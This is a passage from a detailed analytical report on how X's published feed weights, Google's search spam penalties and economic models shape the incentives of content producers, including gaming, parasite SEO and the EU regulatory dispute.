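The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, and the formula contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already received, as the code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. X has added a long comment to the code to make the same point. Many users had divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. On the day of the August release, Malk warned in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post."

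A hypothetical viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points, and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234. The two nearly balance because the report weight is 468 times as large as the like weight, but the viewer is 500 times as likely to like the post as to report it.

If someone else now reports the post, this viewer's score for it changes only if the model's prediction for this viewer changes. According to thezvi, the new system uses which users have engaged with a post to predict how others will respond, so reports from people with similar tastes might raise the predicted chance that this viewer will report it. Coordinated reports could also affect later training or prompt moderators to act. But a report has no fixed point value, so a group that wants to bury a rival's post can't calculate how many reports it needs.

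Some professional advice also confused the two ideas. Social Media Today correctly told brands that the penalties apply only to the viewer in question, but also warned that an account would face "significant reach penalties" if users started reporting or blocking it. The published formula supports that warning only to the extent that those reports change the predictions for other viewers.

### Negative totals and hidden posts

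If the predicted objections outweigh everything else, the sum is negative. X then compresses it into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive sum, but posts with negative sums keep their relative order.

X probably compresses negative total scores into small positive numbers because it later multiplies the scores. For instance, it multiplies a stranger's post by 0.75 and an author's second post by 0.625. A multiplier below 1 raises a negative score, so without compression, a stranger's post at −8 would move up to −6 and overtake a followed account's post at −7. After compression, both scores are positive, and the multiplier lowers the stranger's post as X intended.

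A post in this band has little chance of appearing, since X selects only 50 posts for each feed from a few thousand candidates. Zero therefore works much like a cutoff, except that engagement can bring a post back. For example, a post with a total of −0.1 returns to the normal ranking if the viewer's chance of replying rises by a little over two percentage points.

X also has a separate set of visibility rules, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it entirely, whatever its score. X selects 50 posts but shows only 35, partly to have spares when the rules remove some. The rules are much looser for people who follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, including spam detectors that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. X can reasonably accept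 more false alarms when recommending posts from strangers, but a false alarm on a followed account hides something the viewer asked to see.

### Harm to people who never see the post

X's penalties in the ranking score depend on whether the viewer will object, and the people a post harms may not be its viewers. Suppose a false rumour blames immigrants for a crime. A sympathetic viewer has a 20% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. An immigrant has no chance of liking it, a 10% chance of replying and a 1% chance of reporting it. Under the August weights, the scores are

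sympathetic viewer: 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.38

immigrant: 0 + 0.50 − 2.34 = −1.84

The post does well in the first feed and almost disappears from the second. The penalty spares the immigrant an unpleasant post, which is some benefit, but the rumour still spreads among people inclined to believe it. The viewers most likely to report or correct it rarely see it. The same applies to misinformation that harms its own readers, since people seldom report a claim they believe.

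This is an inference from the formula, and no study has tested it on the 2026 system, but older evidence makes it plausible. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, even though Twitter's formula included heavy penalties for predicted objections.

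After a knife attack in Southport, England, in the summer of 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum-seeker spread on X, and rioters attacked mosques and refugee shelters. Amnesty International (2025) examined X's public code and concluded that the platform's design played a central role in spreading the false narratives. The code can support the claim that X rewarded engagement without enough regard for harm, but it can't show how much the ranking system amplified any particular post, because X had not released the trained models or the data needed to reproduce a feed.

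The visibility rules may catch some of what the score misses. For example, once X has labelled a post as an insult aimed at people, it does not recommend the post to anyone who doesn't follow the author. But many of the rules don't apply when a post is shown to the author's followers, who are also the least likely to object to it. Both safeguards are therefore weakest for a producer whose followers enjoy attacks on some other group.

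### Does provoking anger pay?

Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis of the weights by Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, concluded that divisive posts still draw responses but are "a risky bet". The trade-off rates partly support this. If a provocation raises the average viewer's predicted chance of replying by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.5 points to the post's score. A rise of 0.85 percentage points in the predicted chance of a mute would cancel that gain, as would a rise of 0.21 percentage points in the predicted chance of a report. Many angry people do mute, and provocation lowers the score if it brings more than one predicted mute for every 12 predicted replies.

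Scores vary a good deal around the average, though, because X scores the post separately for each viewer. The post drops mainly in the feeds of people likely to mute the author and keeps its place in the feeds of people who enjoy an argument. Provocation is therefore probably a bad strategy for a brand that wants to reach everyone, but an account that relies on habitual arguers loses mostly viewers it would not have kept anyway.

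In July 2026 thezvi wrote that going viral on X required provoking people into responding, and that successful posts had always been "at least a little bit toxic". thezvi also used the article to ask readers for replies on X, because replies had an outsized effect on a post's visibility. This is one writer's frank account of what the ranking rewarded, written before X published the August weights.

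*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the feeds it collected in September and October 2024 favoured posts at odds with users' values. It also suggests that replies play a part. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but were where people engaged with posts that conflicted with their values. Democrats replied to such posts more, and saw more of them.

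The 2023 weights could explain why replies mattered so much when they made up only 6.8% of interactions. If those weights still applied in 2024, the predictions matched what people did, and every other interaction was a like, then for every 100 interactions, replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5 = 92 points and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 47. With the August 2026 reply weight of 5, replies would contribute only 34. The study was observational and predates the 2026 weights, so it provides little evidence of how strong the effect is now.

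Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the coverage by saying that the problem was out of date. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", but said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July had reduced it by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a bonus of 15 points, which multiplies the reply weight by four. X has not released the figures or explained how it measured ragebait. The change could well have helped, because after the discount for strangers, a unit of reply probability is now worth 20 points on a mutual follower's post and 3.75 on a stranger's. But it works by ranking friends' posts above strangers' provocations, and friends who post provocations get the bonus too.

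### How producers responded to the releases

No published study appears to have measured how people changed their posts after either release. What exists is advice, testimony and X's own countermeasures.

In January 2026, nearly three years after X first released its weights, users were still sharing the 2023 numbers as a guide to a system that X had since rebuilt. One user told producers to answer every comment because a reply that the author responds to counted "75x higher than a like". That was wrong even in 2023, when such a reply had a weight of 75 and a like had a weight of 0.5, a ratio of 150. By August 2026, the published list had no term for replies that the author responds to.

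In August, Foreground Digital advised producers to write posts that people would want to forward, and argued that nobody could beg for a copied link as they could for a like. X seems to have doubted this. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread on the latest code, Mick found new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and a check for "copy link bait". X had added the labels on 19 November, three months after it revealed that a copied link was worth 40 times as much as a like. It may have done so because producers had started to ask for copied links, or because it expected them to.

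Unlike Facebook's demotion of engagement bait, X's reply-bait label stops predicted replies from adding to a post's score. A producer could make up for a halved score with twice as many replies, but no number of replies makes up for a weight of zero. The producer would have to attract another kind of engagement or word the request so that the detector misses it. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X had put the rule into effect.

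Researchers could still measure the response to the August release by counting posts that ask for replies or copied links before and after 13 August, and comparing X with a platform that published no weights. X had been using some of the weights before it published them, so a jump in mid-August would suggest that producers were responding to the published information. The comparison would become less reliable as X made further changes to its algorithm. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more by 20 October.

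### What publication reveals and what it leaves out

Publishing the weights made changes visible. Mick's record shows the weight on "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in early December. By contrast, when Facebook cut the strength of Sparing Sharing by 80%, the public found out only because insiders talked to reporters. But published weights are still easy to misread. The "not interested" penalty grew in points, but the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months. The penalty therefore went from 86 times the weight on a like to 79 times, and fewer likes were needed to offset it.

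X withheld the prompts that tell its Grok-based classifiers what to look for, and redacted several of the cut-offs above which a post counts as severe. It probably did so to prevent gaming, which was also why Twitter held back the training code for most of its policy-violation detectors in 2023. Publishing the weights but not the prompts makes some sense. The weights show producers which reactions are worth most, but not how probable those reactions are for any viewer. With a classifier's prompt, they could privately test rewordings against a similar language model until one passed.

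X's new "Under the Hood" page, part of the same release, may also help such a producer. It lets anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts. The file can alert honest users to a hidden demotion, but a producer can also use it to test whether different wordings stop the labels. Such tests are slow because the file gives only monthly totals.

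Meta, by contrast, keeps the strength of its demotions secret so that producers can't work out how to offset them. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* tells users that hiding a post will limit similar content in their feed, but Meta does not publish the weight on a predicted "hide". Narayanan thought the risk of gaming was not, in principle, an argument against transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and make their ranking harder to exploit, though Twitter had just lost many of the engineers who would do this. In economists' models, whether secrecy protects a score depends on how producers respond.

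Researchers have mostly complained that X's disclosures were partial. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* described the 2023 code as "highly redacted". *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that the move to a Grok-based model had made the code less informative, because any political preference would now lie in what the model had learned rather than in a line of code that outsiders could read. Many Slashdot readers objected that nobody outside X can check whether the site runs the public code. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people could run the ranker themselves, which lets them test the published version but doesn't prove that X uses it.

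EU law requires less detail than X has published. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform can probably comply by saying that it considers how likely a user is to reply to a post or report it, without revealing that the respective weights are 5 and −234. Article 40 also lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain how their systems are designed and how they work. A regulator could use that power to check a penalty's strength without disclosing the number to producers.

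## Google's penalties on low-quality pages and borrowed reputation

Google's search penalties depend mainly on the page and its website, whereas X's depend on how a viewer is likely to react to a post. The public record of Google's penalties goes back to 2011. Google keeps its weights secret but announces its major updates, so outsiders can compare search results before and after each one.

### Panda, Penguin and the helpful-content updates

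In February 2011 Google introduced Panda, an update aimed at "content farms", which published huge numbers of cheaply produced articles on whatever people were searching for. Google asked outside raters questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card details, then built a classifier to predict their answers. The resulting quality score applied to a whole site, so a low score demoted harmless pages along with the bad ones, as Facebook's account-wide penalty for misinformation later did.

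As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a page's final score is its relevance to the search multiplied by the average quality of its site. A site with 900 pages of quality 0.9 and 100 pages of quality 0.1 averages 0.82. If the owner deletes the 100 poor pages, the average rises to 0.9 and every remaining page's score rises by almost 10%. Many owners pruned their sites in this way, as Google wanted, but others split their sites up. HubPages, which hosted articles by many writers, began moving each writer to a separate subdomain (an address such as writer.example.com) in the summer of 2011, and told the Wall Street Journal that traffic was recovering. The move separated the better writers' scores from those of the worst, but did not improve any article.

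Penguin followed in April 2012 and lowered the ranking of sites whose incoming links looked artificial. Google treats a link from one site to another roughly as a recommendation, so owners had been buying links and building networks of sites that linked to each other. After Penguin, owners asked other sites to remove the links and, from October 2012, could use a "disavow" tool to ask Google to ignore them. One owner in the forum thread *Is the Penguin algorithmic penalty on a page basis* had tried both and was considering relaunching the same content on a new domain, but worried mainly that Google would pass the old links on to the new address.

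Because links come from other people's sites, a business could try to harm a rival by buying bad links to it. In 2016 Google changed Penguin so that it mostly ignored artificial links instead of demoting the site that received them. That protected innocent sites, but it also made buying links less risky, since a buyer who was caught might lose only what it spent on the links.

From August 2022, Google's helpful-content updates targeted sites whose articles seemed written for search engines rather than for readers. GSQi, a search consultancy, describes this as another site-level penalty, which lowered a site's rankings broadly once the classifier applied to it. The September 2023 update hit many small independent sites, and Google merged the system into its main ranking in March 2024.

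Some of the owners later met Google staff. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that takes the owners' side, Google acknowledged that it had unintentionally destroyed good sites but offered no quick way to recover. GSQi reports that a Google vice president told owners that all ranking worked page by page, which contradicted what other Google staff had said for years. This claim could have led owners to rewrite individual pages while the site's score still lowered the ranking of every page.

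Nobody outside Google knows how many honest sites lost traffic. Site owners who complain are not a representative sample, and they may overrate their own sites. But a mistake by a site-level detector is unusually harmful, because a small publisher can lose most of its readers at once. Google could estimate the error rate by asking people to rate a random sample of demoted sites without telling them that the sites had been demoted.

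### A year of product searches

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) ran the best outside test of these updates in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They wrote 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. They first collected results on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from 26 October until 19 September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates in that time, including three helpful-content updates and three aimed at product reviews.

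The researchers counted *affiliate links*, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. They also manually sorted the sites each engine returned most often into categories such as magazines, shops and spam. They used ChatNoir, a simple search engine built for research that covers 200 million popular pages, as a baseline.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Frequent sites classed as spam |
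|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection that ChatNoir draws on had affiliate links. On average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results had more of these links and simpler, more repetitive text. Good review sites use affiliate links too, but every page the researchers inspected with more than 100 of them came from a spam site.

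Google's updates reduced the spam. To track the worst pages, the researchers used the number of affiliate links that only 5% of results exceeded. In Google's results this number fell sharply after September 2022, while in Bing's and DuckDuckGo's it kept rising until about January 2023, so Google's updates are more likely to have caused the fall. Google's number fell again after the February and April updates. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly became more common in the results again. Outright spam sites usually disappeared permanently, but some review farms, which mass-produce shallow product lists, vanished after an update and later came back.

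The largest fall is the hardest to attribute, because Google released a helpful-content update and a product-review update between the first two collections and the study cannot separate their effects. Google's results contained less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, so the study does not show that Google got worse, despite its title. On the same measure, Bing's affiliate spam fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Text became more repetitive in all three engines' results. The researchers measured this as the ratio of different words to total words, which tends to fall as pages get longer, so longer pages could account for part of the change.

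Spammers also took over existing reputations. Some spam domains had probably been legitimate sites before someone sold or hijacked them. Others first looked like ordinary review sites, then switched to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often, and Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that adding a low-quality review section to a respectable publication was profitable.

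### Renting a good name

Such a section is profitable because its new pages inherit the host's site-level score. Google's current policy, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse (Parasite SEO) Policy*, states "a presumption that individual pages (including new pages) match the overall quality" of the domain.

Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its pages. In the simplified formula, a lender's page with a relevance of 10 scores 2 on the lender's own domain, where average quality is 0.2. The same page scores 9 on a newspaper's domain, where the average is 0.9, so the lender will pay to publish it there. The newspaper risks little. If it has 1,000 pages, adding one of quality 0.1 lowers its average by less than 0.1%, and adding 100 lowers it by only about 8%. Lowering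 a site's average is therefore a weak deterrent against large hosts, which can rent out many pages before their own articles' scores fall much.

In March 2024 Google banned the practice under the name *site reputation abuse*. It began enforcing the ban in the US that May through *manual actions*, penalties that a human reviewer imposes on a site or part of one. Click Intelligence, a marketing agency, listed USA Today, CNN and the Daily Mail among the publications affected. The agency also told clients that partner content was safe if the host directly oversaw it. In September, Google's rules still discussed "close involvement" by the host, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* (2024).

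A host could try to qualify for that exception by changing its contracts without changing its pages. Google examined white-label services (in which an outside firm runs a section under the host's brand), licensing deals and partial ownership, and closed the exception on 19 November 2024. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) states that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the third-party nature of such content. Freelance articles and affiliate links were still acceptable unless they were meant to exploit the host's ranking, so reviewers now had to judge purpose, which is easier to dispute than a contract.

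According to the same page, moving penalised content to another folder or subdomain of the same site does not solve the problem and may bring wider penalties, so HubPages' method would not work here. Moving it to another established site may start the same problem there. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation to borrow is usually fine, provided the old site does not redirect visitors to it.

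Enforcement reached Europe in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) quotes a specialist who found that nearly all the white-label sections in one set of Italian results had gone. *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reports that, a week later, third-party coupon pages on news sites had disappeared from the top German results for discount codes. These observations cover only a few searches, but they show that a manual action could remove third-party pages quickly.

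### The dispute in Europe

European publishers did not deny selling access to their reputation. *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), by the trade association News Media Europe, describes a publisher that hosts sponsored content as "attempting to monetise its reputation to fund its essential public service". Publishers earned that reputation and have always traded on it when selling advertising space. But a site's reputation is useful for ranking only if the publisher's standards apply to all its pages. If a newspaper publishes whatever a lender sends it, the site's score misleads both Google and the reader.

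The publishers' complaint about enforcement is stronger. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*, cites an example from Richard Reeves of the Association of Online Publishers. A publisher dropped its outside coupon providers and ran the section itself, but it still received a manual penalty, and its voucher traffic never recovered. If the section was in-house, the penalty looks like a false positive even under Google's stricter rule. Reeves did not name the publisher, and Google says it does not take sites' claims about their content at face value.

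Google may also have a conflict of interest. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, alleged that Google launched its own coupon services right after penalising its rivals. Kirkwood reports that Höppner had also represented ActMeraki, a German media company that complained to the European Commission about the policy.

On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes extra duties on the largest platforms. The Act requires Google to rank business users on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and Google can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that the policy appeared to hit "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". Google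 called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced them on 28 August. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions of this kind have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since 30 August, wherever the publisher is based. For searches made there, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

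In the example, separation lowers the score of the lender's page from 9 back to 2, its score on the lender's own domain. This removes the advantage without adding a punishment, so a mistaken separation harms an honest section less than a mistaken manual action would. But Search Engine Journal notes that a separated section does not lose the host's ranking signals immediately, so a lender could profit in the meantime and then move to another host.

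Google also changed its test worldwide, and the host's involvement counts again. Reviewers now ask whether the host gave the content "sufficient input, editorial oversight, or contribution". They also consider whether the design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for the content, and whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. A publisher could easily match the design and name an editor. Google says the factors are not a checklist, but the new test brings back some of the room for such arrangements that Google removed in November 2024.

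A Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of the policy, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. That goes too far, since the policy survives outside the area and separation remains possible inside it. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement. It had aimed to finish its investigation within 12 months, but that date passed in November 2026, apparently without a decision. (The €890 million fine that Google received under the same law in July 2026 was for favouring its own search services and restricting app developers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*.)

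The split gives researchers an unusually good test, because they could run the same searches from inside and outside the area and measure how far the penalised sections rise where the manual action no longer applies. Collecting the results has become harder, though. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to suspected rank trackers, the automated tools that record search positions. Estimates of the affected share range from 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. Researchers running a study like Bevendorff and colleagues' would now need to check that they were getting the same results as ordinary users.

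### Mass-produced AI text

Google's March 2024 rules also banned "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings. As *SlopShape* (2026) notes, the rule applies whether "automation, humans or a combination are involved", because detectors are unreliable on reworded AI text. In April 2024, Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but it did not publish a method that others could check.

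The supply of such text has since grown quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked domains and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

AI-written text seems to be at a modest disadvantage in Google's results. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite found that AI had written 14% of the articles ranking in Google, and that these tended to rank lower than human ones. In 2026 Ahrefs, which sells search data, checked about 100,000 pages for signs that Google had indexed them. It found such signs for 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of pages that were mostly AI text, according to Search Engine Journal. Neither comparison shows that Google penalises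 AI writing as such, because pages written by AI may also be worse or belong to weaker sites.

Results from Bing are less reassuring. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) classed 10% of the sites in Bing's results for 2,000 how-to searches as mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3% of sites in a random sample of the web. It found no significant evidence that Bing ranked the machine-written sites lower. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) put the share in Bing's 2025 results at 13.6% and found at least one such site in the top 20 results for about two-thirds of its searches. The researchers describe this as a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

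Daniliants' *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* describes an experiment in which the search company SE Ranking published 2,000 unedited AI articles on 20 new domains. Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days, but by the third month only 3% were still in the top 100 results. The domains had no reputation and no links from other sites, so human-written articles might have dropped out as well. Either way, the AI articles did not keep their rankings for long on new domains, which gives anyone who mass-produces such text a reason to look for an established site to publish it on.

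## Economic models of producers who respond to weights

The platform cases show what some producers did, but seldom what they would have done under different weights. Economic models can be used to explore how producers would respond to other weights, though only for the simplified producers they assume. The models also account for competition. Gaming benefits a producer only if it lifts their post above someone else's, and the other producer may be gaming too.

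### Two producers and one user

In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues model two producers competing for one user, who would value one producer's item more than the other's. The platform predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and likes. For each item and behaviour, the prediction is

y = v + b + ξ + e

Here v is the item's value to the user, and b is a bias, since people click on some things they don't value. The term ξ (xi) is random prediction error, and e is the effort the producer puts into gaming that behaviour. The platform gives each prediction a weight w and ranks the item with the higher weighted sum first. Weights can't be negative, but the model still covers penalties, because a penalty for being reported amounts to a reward for not being reported.

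Without gaming, each behaviour is more common on the better item. Milli and colleagues call the expected gap the behaviour's *value-faithfulness* (VF), and it would normally be larger for likes than for clicks. Putting effort e into gaming a behaviour costs the producer ½·A·e², where A is larger for behaviours that are harder to game. Each producer maximises its chance of ranking first minus this cost.

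A little extra effort on one behaviour raises the chance of ranking first by f·w, where f measures how likely the two scores are to be nearly tied. The same effort costs A·e. At the best choice the two are equal, so

e = f·w / A

For all behaviours together, this is f·A⁻¹w. Producers therefore concentrate on behaviours with high weights and low gaming costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 0.4 for clicks and 1.2 for likes, that each prediction error has a variance of 1, and that both weights are 0.5. The better item then leads by 0.8 on average and ranks first 79% of the time, and f is 0.29. If A is 1 for clicks and 4 for likes, each producer puts 0.145 into gaming clicks and 0.036 into gaming likes. Both scores rise by 0.09, so the average lead and the chance of ranking first don't change, but each producer is worse off by 0.013, on a scale where ranking first is worth 1.

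If clicks became ten times easier to game, each producer would spend 0.108 on gaming, about eight times as much, and the user would still see the better item first 79% of the time. Gaming is equally easy for each producer and they have the same f, so they game equally and the effects cancel out, however easy gaming is. The best weights for the user are therefore the same as they would be without gaming, proportional to each behaviour's gap divided by the variance of its error. In the example these are 0.25 for clicks and 0.75 for likes, which raise the 79% to 81%. Producers would prefer more weight on behaviours that are hard to game, since they would waste less effort.

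This result depends on the assumption that users care only about whether the better item comes first. If every party makes its posts angrier to win comments, the order may not change, but users get an angrier feed.

### When one producer games more cheaply

The cancellation also fails if the producers have different costs. Suppose the producer of the worse item can game clicks at a tenth of the other's cost, so that A is 0.1 instead of 1. With equal weights, the better item's average lead, g, must satisfy

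g = 0.8 + f(g) × (0.25/1 − 0.25/0.1) = 0.8 − 2.25·f(g)

The solution is about −0.09, so the worse item is now slightly ahead on average. The table shows how often the better item ranks first under three choices of weights.

| Who games clicks more cheaply | Clicks 0.5, likes 0.5 | Clicks 0.25, likes 0.75 | Likes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Producer of the worse item | 46% | 78% | 80% |
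| Producer of the better item | 89% | 84% | 80% |

Moving weight from clicks to likes gains the user 2 percentage points when both producers find gaming equally easy, but 32 when the producer of the worse item finds it easier. If the producer of the better item finds it easier, gaming helps the user. A platform therefore needs to know which producers find a behaviour easy to game, as well as how easy it is. Producers probably do differ in this way. There is weak evidence that skilled news sites recovered faster from Facebook's engagement-bait penalty, but it does not show whether those sites had better content.

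### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues applied their formula to a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and gave each of the five other reactions a value equal to its correlation with "love". They estimated weights from one month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only those with at least 100,000 views.

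Their weights favoured "love" and "wow". They selected links with more user value, less misinformation and better-quality sources than Facebook's 2017 weights did. They also did better than weights that ignored prediction error. The misinformation result is more informative than the user-value result, because fact-checkers measured misinformation independently, whereas the measure of user value came from the same reactions as the weights.

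The test assumes that producers do not respond, so it cannot show whether their gaming would cancel out. Publishers wrote these links under Facebook's weights, and might have pursued "love" and "wow" reactions if those had counted for more.

### Clickbait that comes with quality

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let producers choose both an item's quality, q, and its amount of clickbait or other gaming, g. In their linear example,

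engagement = q + g

cost to the producer = q + γ·g

benefit to the user = α + q − g/t

A unit of quality costs 1, and a unit of clickbait costs γ (gamma), which is less than 1. The benefit of an item made without effort is α, and the user's tolerance for clickbait is t. The user accepts only items with a benefit of at least zero, and the platform recommends the most engaging of these.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical and clickbait has a production cost, items with more clickbait have at least as much quality as items with less. Producers add clickbait first because it raises engagement at a lower cost than quality does. Once the user's benefit falls to zero, producers who add more clickbait must also add enough quality to keep the user.

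They also prove that in the linear example with identical users, the average quality that users consume falls as clickbait becomes costlier, because producers still need clickbait to compete and have less left to spend on quality. The averages are easy to work out with two producers, α = 1 and t = 1. Reaching the user is worth 1, each producer picks a total spend at random between 0 and 1, and the bigger spender wins.

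| Cost of clickbait, γ | Quality consumed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Quality falls steeply, but in this example the user is better off because the items also contain less clickbait. The drop in quality is therefore a poor argument against making clickbait costlier. If recommendations were random, producers would spend nothing on clickbait or quality, and this user would get a benefit of 1, more than in any row of the table. Immorlica and colleagues prove that identical users always do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations if α is positive. When users' tolerances differ, engagement ranking can do better.

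All of this assumes that users judge an item before they consume it and refuse anything that would leave them worse off. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always do so. The assumption is especially strong for clickbait, which works by getting people to click before they can judge the story. If readers learn that a story is disappointing only after they click, a producer can add clickbait without adding quality. The low-quality sites that NewsWhip found among Facebook's top stories in July 2018 seem to fit this case better.

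Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between gaming and quality in survey data on tweets from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured gaming by how angry the tweet's author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, because the correlation could equally mean that anger attracts likes.

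### When penalties sustain effort

Penalties have a clearer benefit in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023). The paper models a platform that gradually learns which producers make good content. Standard learning algorithms adjust less and less as data accumulates, so a producer's effort today comes to have little effect on tomorrow's recommendations. Producers who care more about the near future eventually make almost no effort. For example, if a producer's payoff falls by the square of its effort, producers value each round 10% less than the one before, and the learning rate in round t is 1/√t, then effort can't exceed about 9/√t, which is 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round one million.

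Hu and colleagues show that an algorithm that punishes low quality can stop producers' effort from shrinking over time. But in the first version of their model, the platform observes every producer's content without error after each round. Producers have no faulty detector to exploit, so the penalty can only make them work harder.

Platforms can also reward effort with exposure. In the model from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), the most profitable algorithm recommends some items that aren't worth the viewer's time, because the exposure encourages producers to improve.

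### Filters and disguised wording

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model a filter that blocks content past a boundary. A user means to say x but can publish z instead, to gain attention by following a harmful trend. If z passes the filter, the user's payoff is

z·e − c·‖z − x‖²

where e is the direction of the trend and c is the cost of departing from what the user meant. If the filter blocks z, the user gets nothing from the trend but still pays the cost of any change.

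In one dimension, let higher numbers mean closer to the trend, and set e = 1 and c = 0.5. Without a filter, every user exaggerates by 1. The table shows the effect of a filter that blocks everything above 1.2.

| What the user means | Published without a filter | Published with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | nothing |

Two of the four users end up at the boundary, the pattern Zuckerberg complained about in 2018. Here it is an improvement, because both users would have gone past the boundary without the filter. Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance between what users mean and what they publish, counting only users whose original message would have passed the filter. They prove that a filter never increases this distortion. For the user at 0.5, it falls from 1 to 0.49.

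They recommend placing the boundary where a lot of content lies close to it, while limiting how many users the filter blocks. Finding the best boundary is NP-hard even for simple linear filters, so no known method solves every case quickly. They therefore use an approximation, which they tested only on artificial data, with 500 posts in the main experiment.

The reassuring result about distortion holds only if the filter scores a post by its actual meaning. Ahmadi and colleagues cite research on users who disguise hashtags and key terms to get past moderators. Coded spellings, such as a symbol in place of a letter, serve the same purpose, and TikTok's detectors check for variations on listed keywords. Readers who know the code still understand the post. In the example, the user at 3 could publish the original message in coded words that the filter scores as 1.2. Measured harm would fall by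 more than half while the real harm stayed the same. People with harmless reasons to use a blocked word might have to adopt the code too.

### Weak, random and secret rewards

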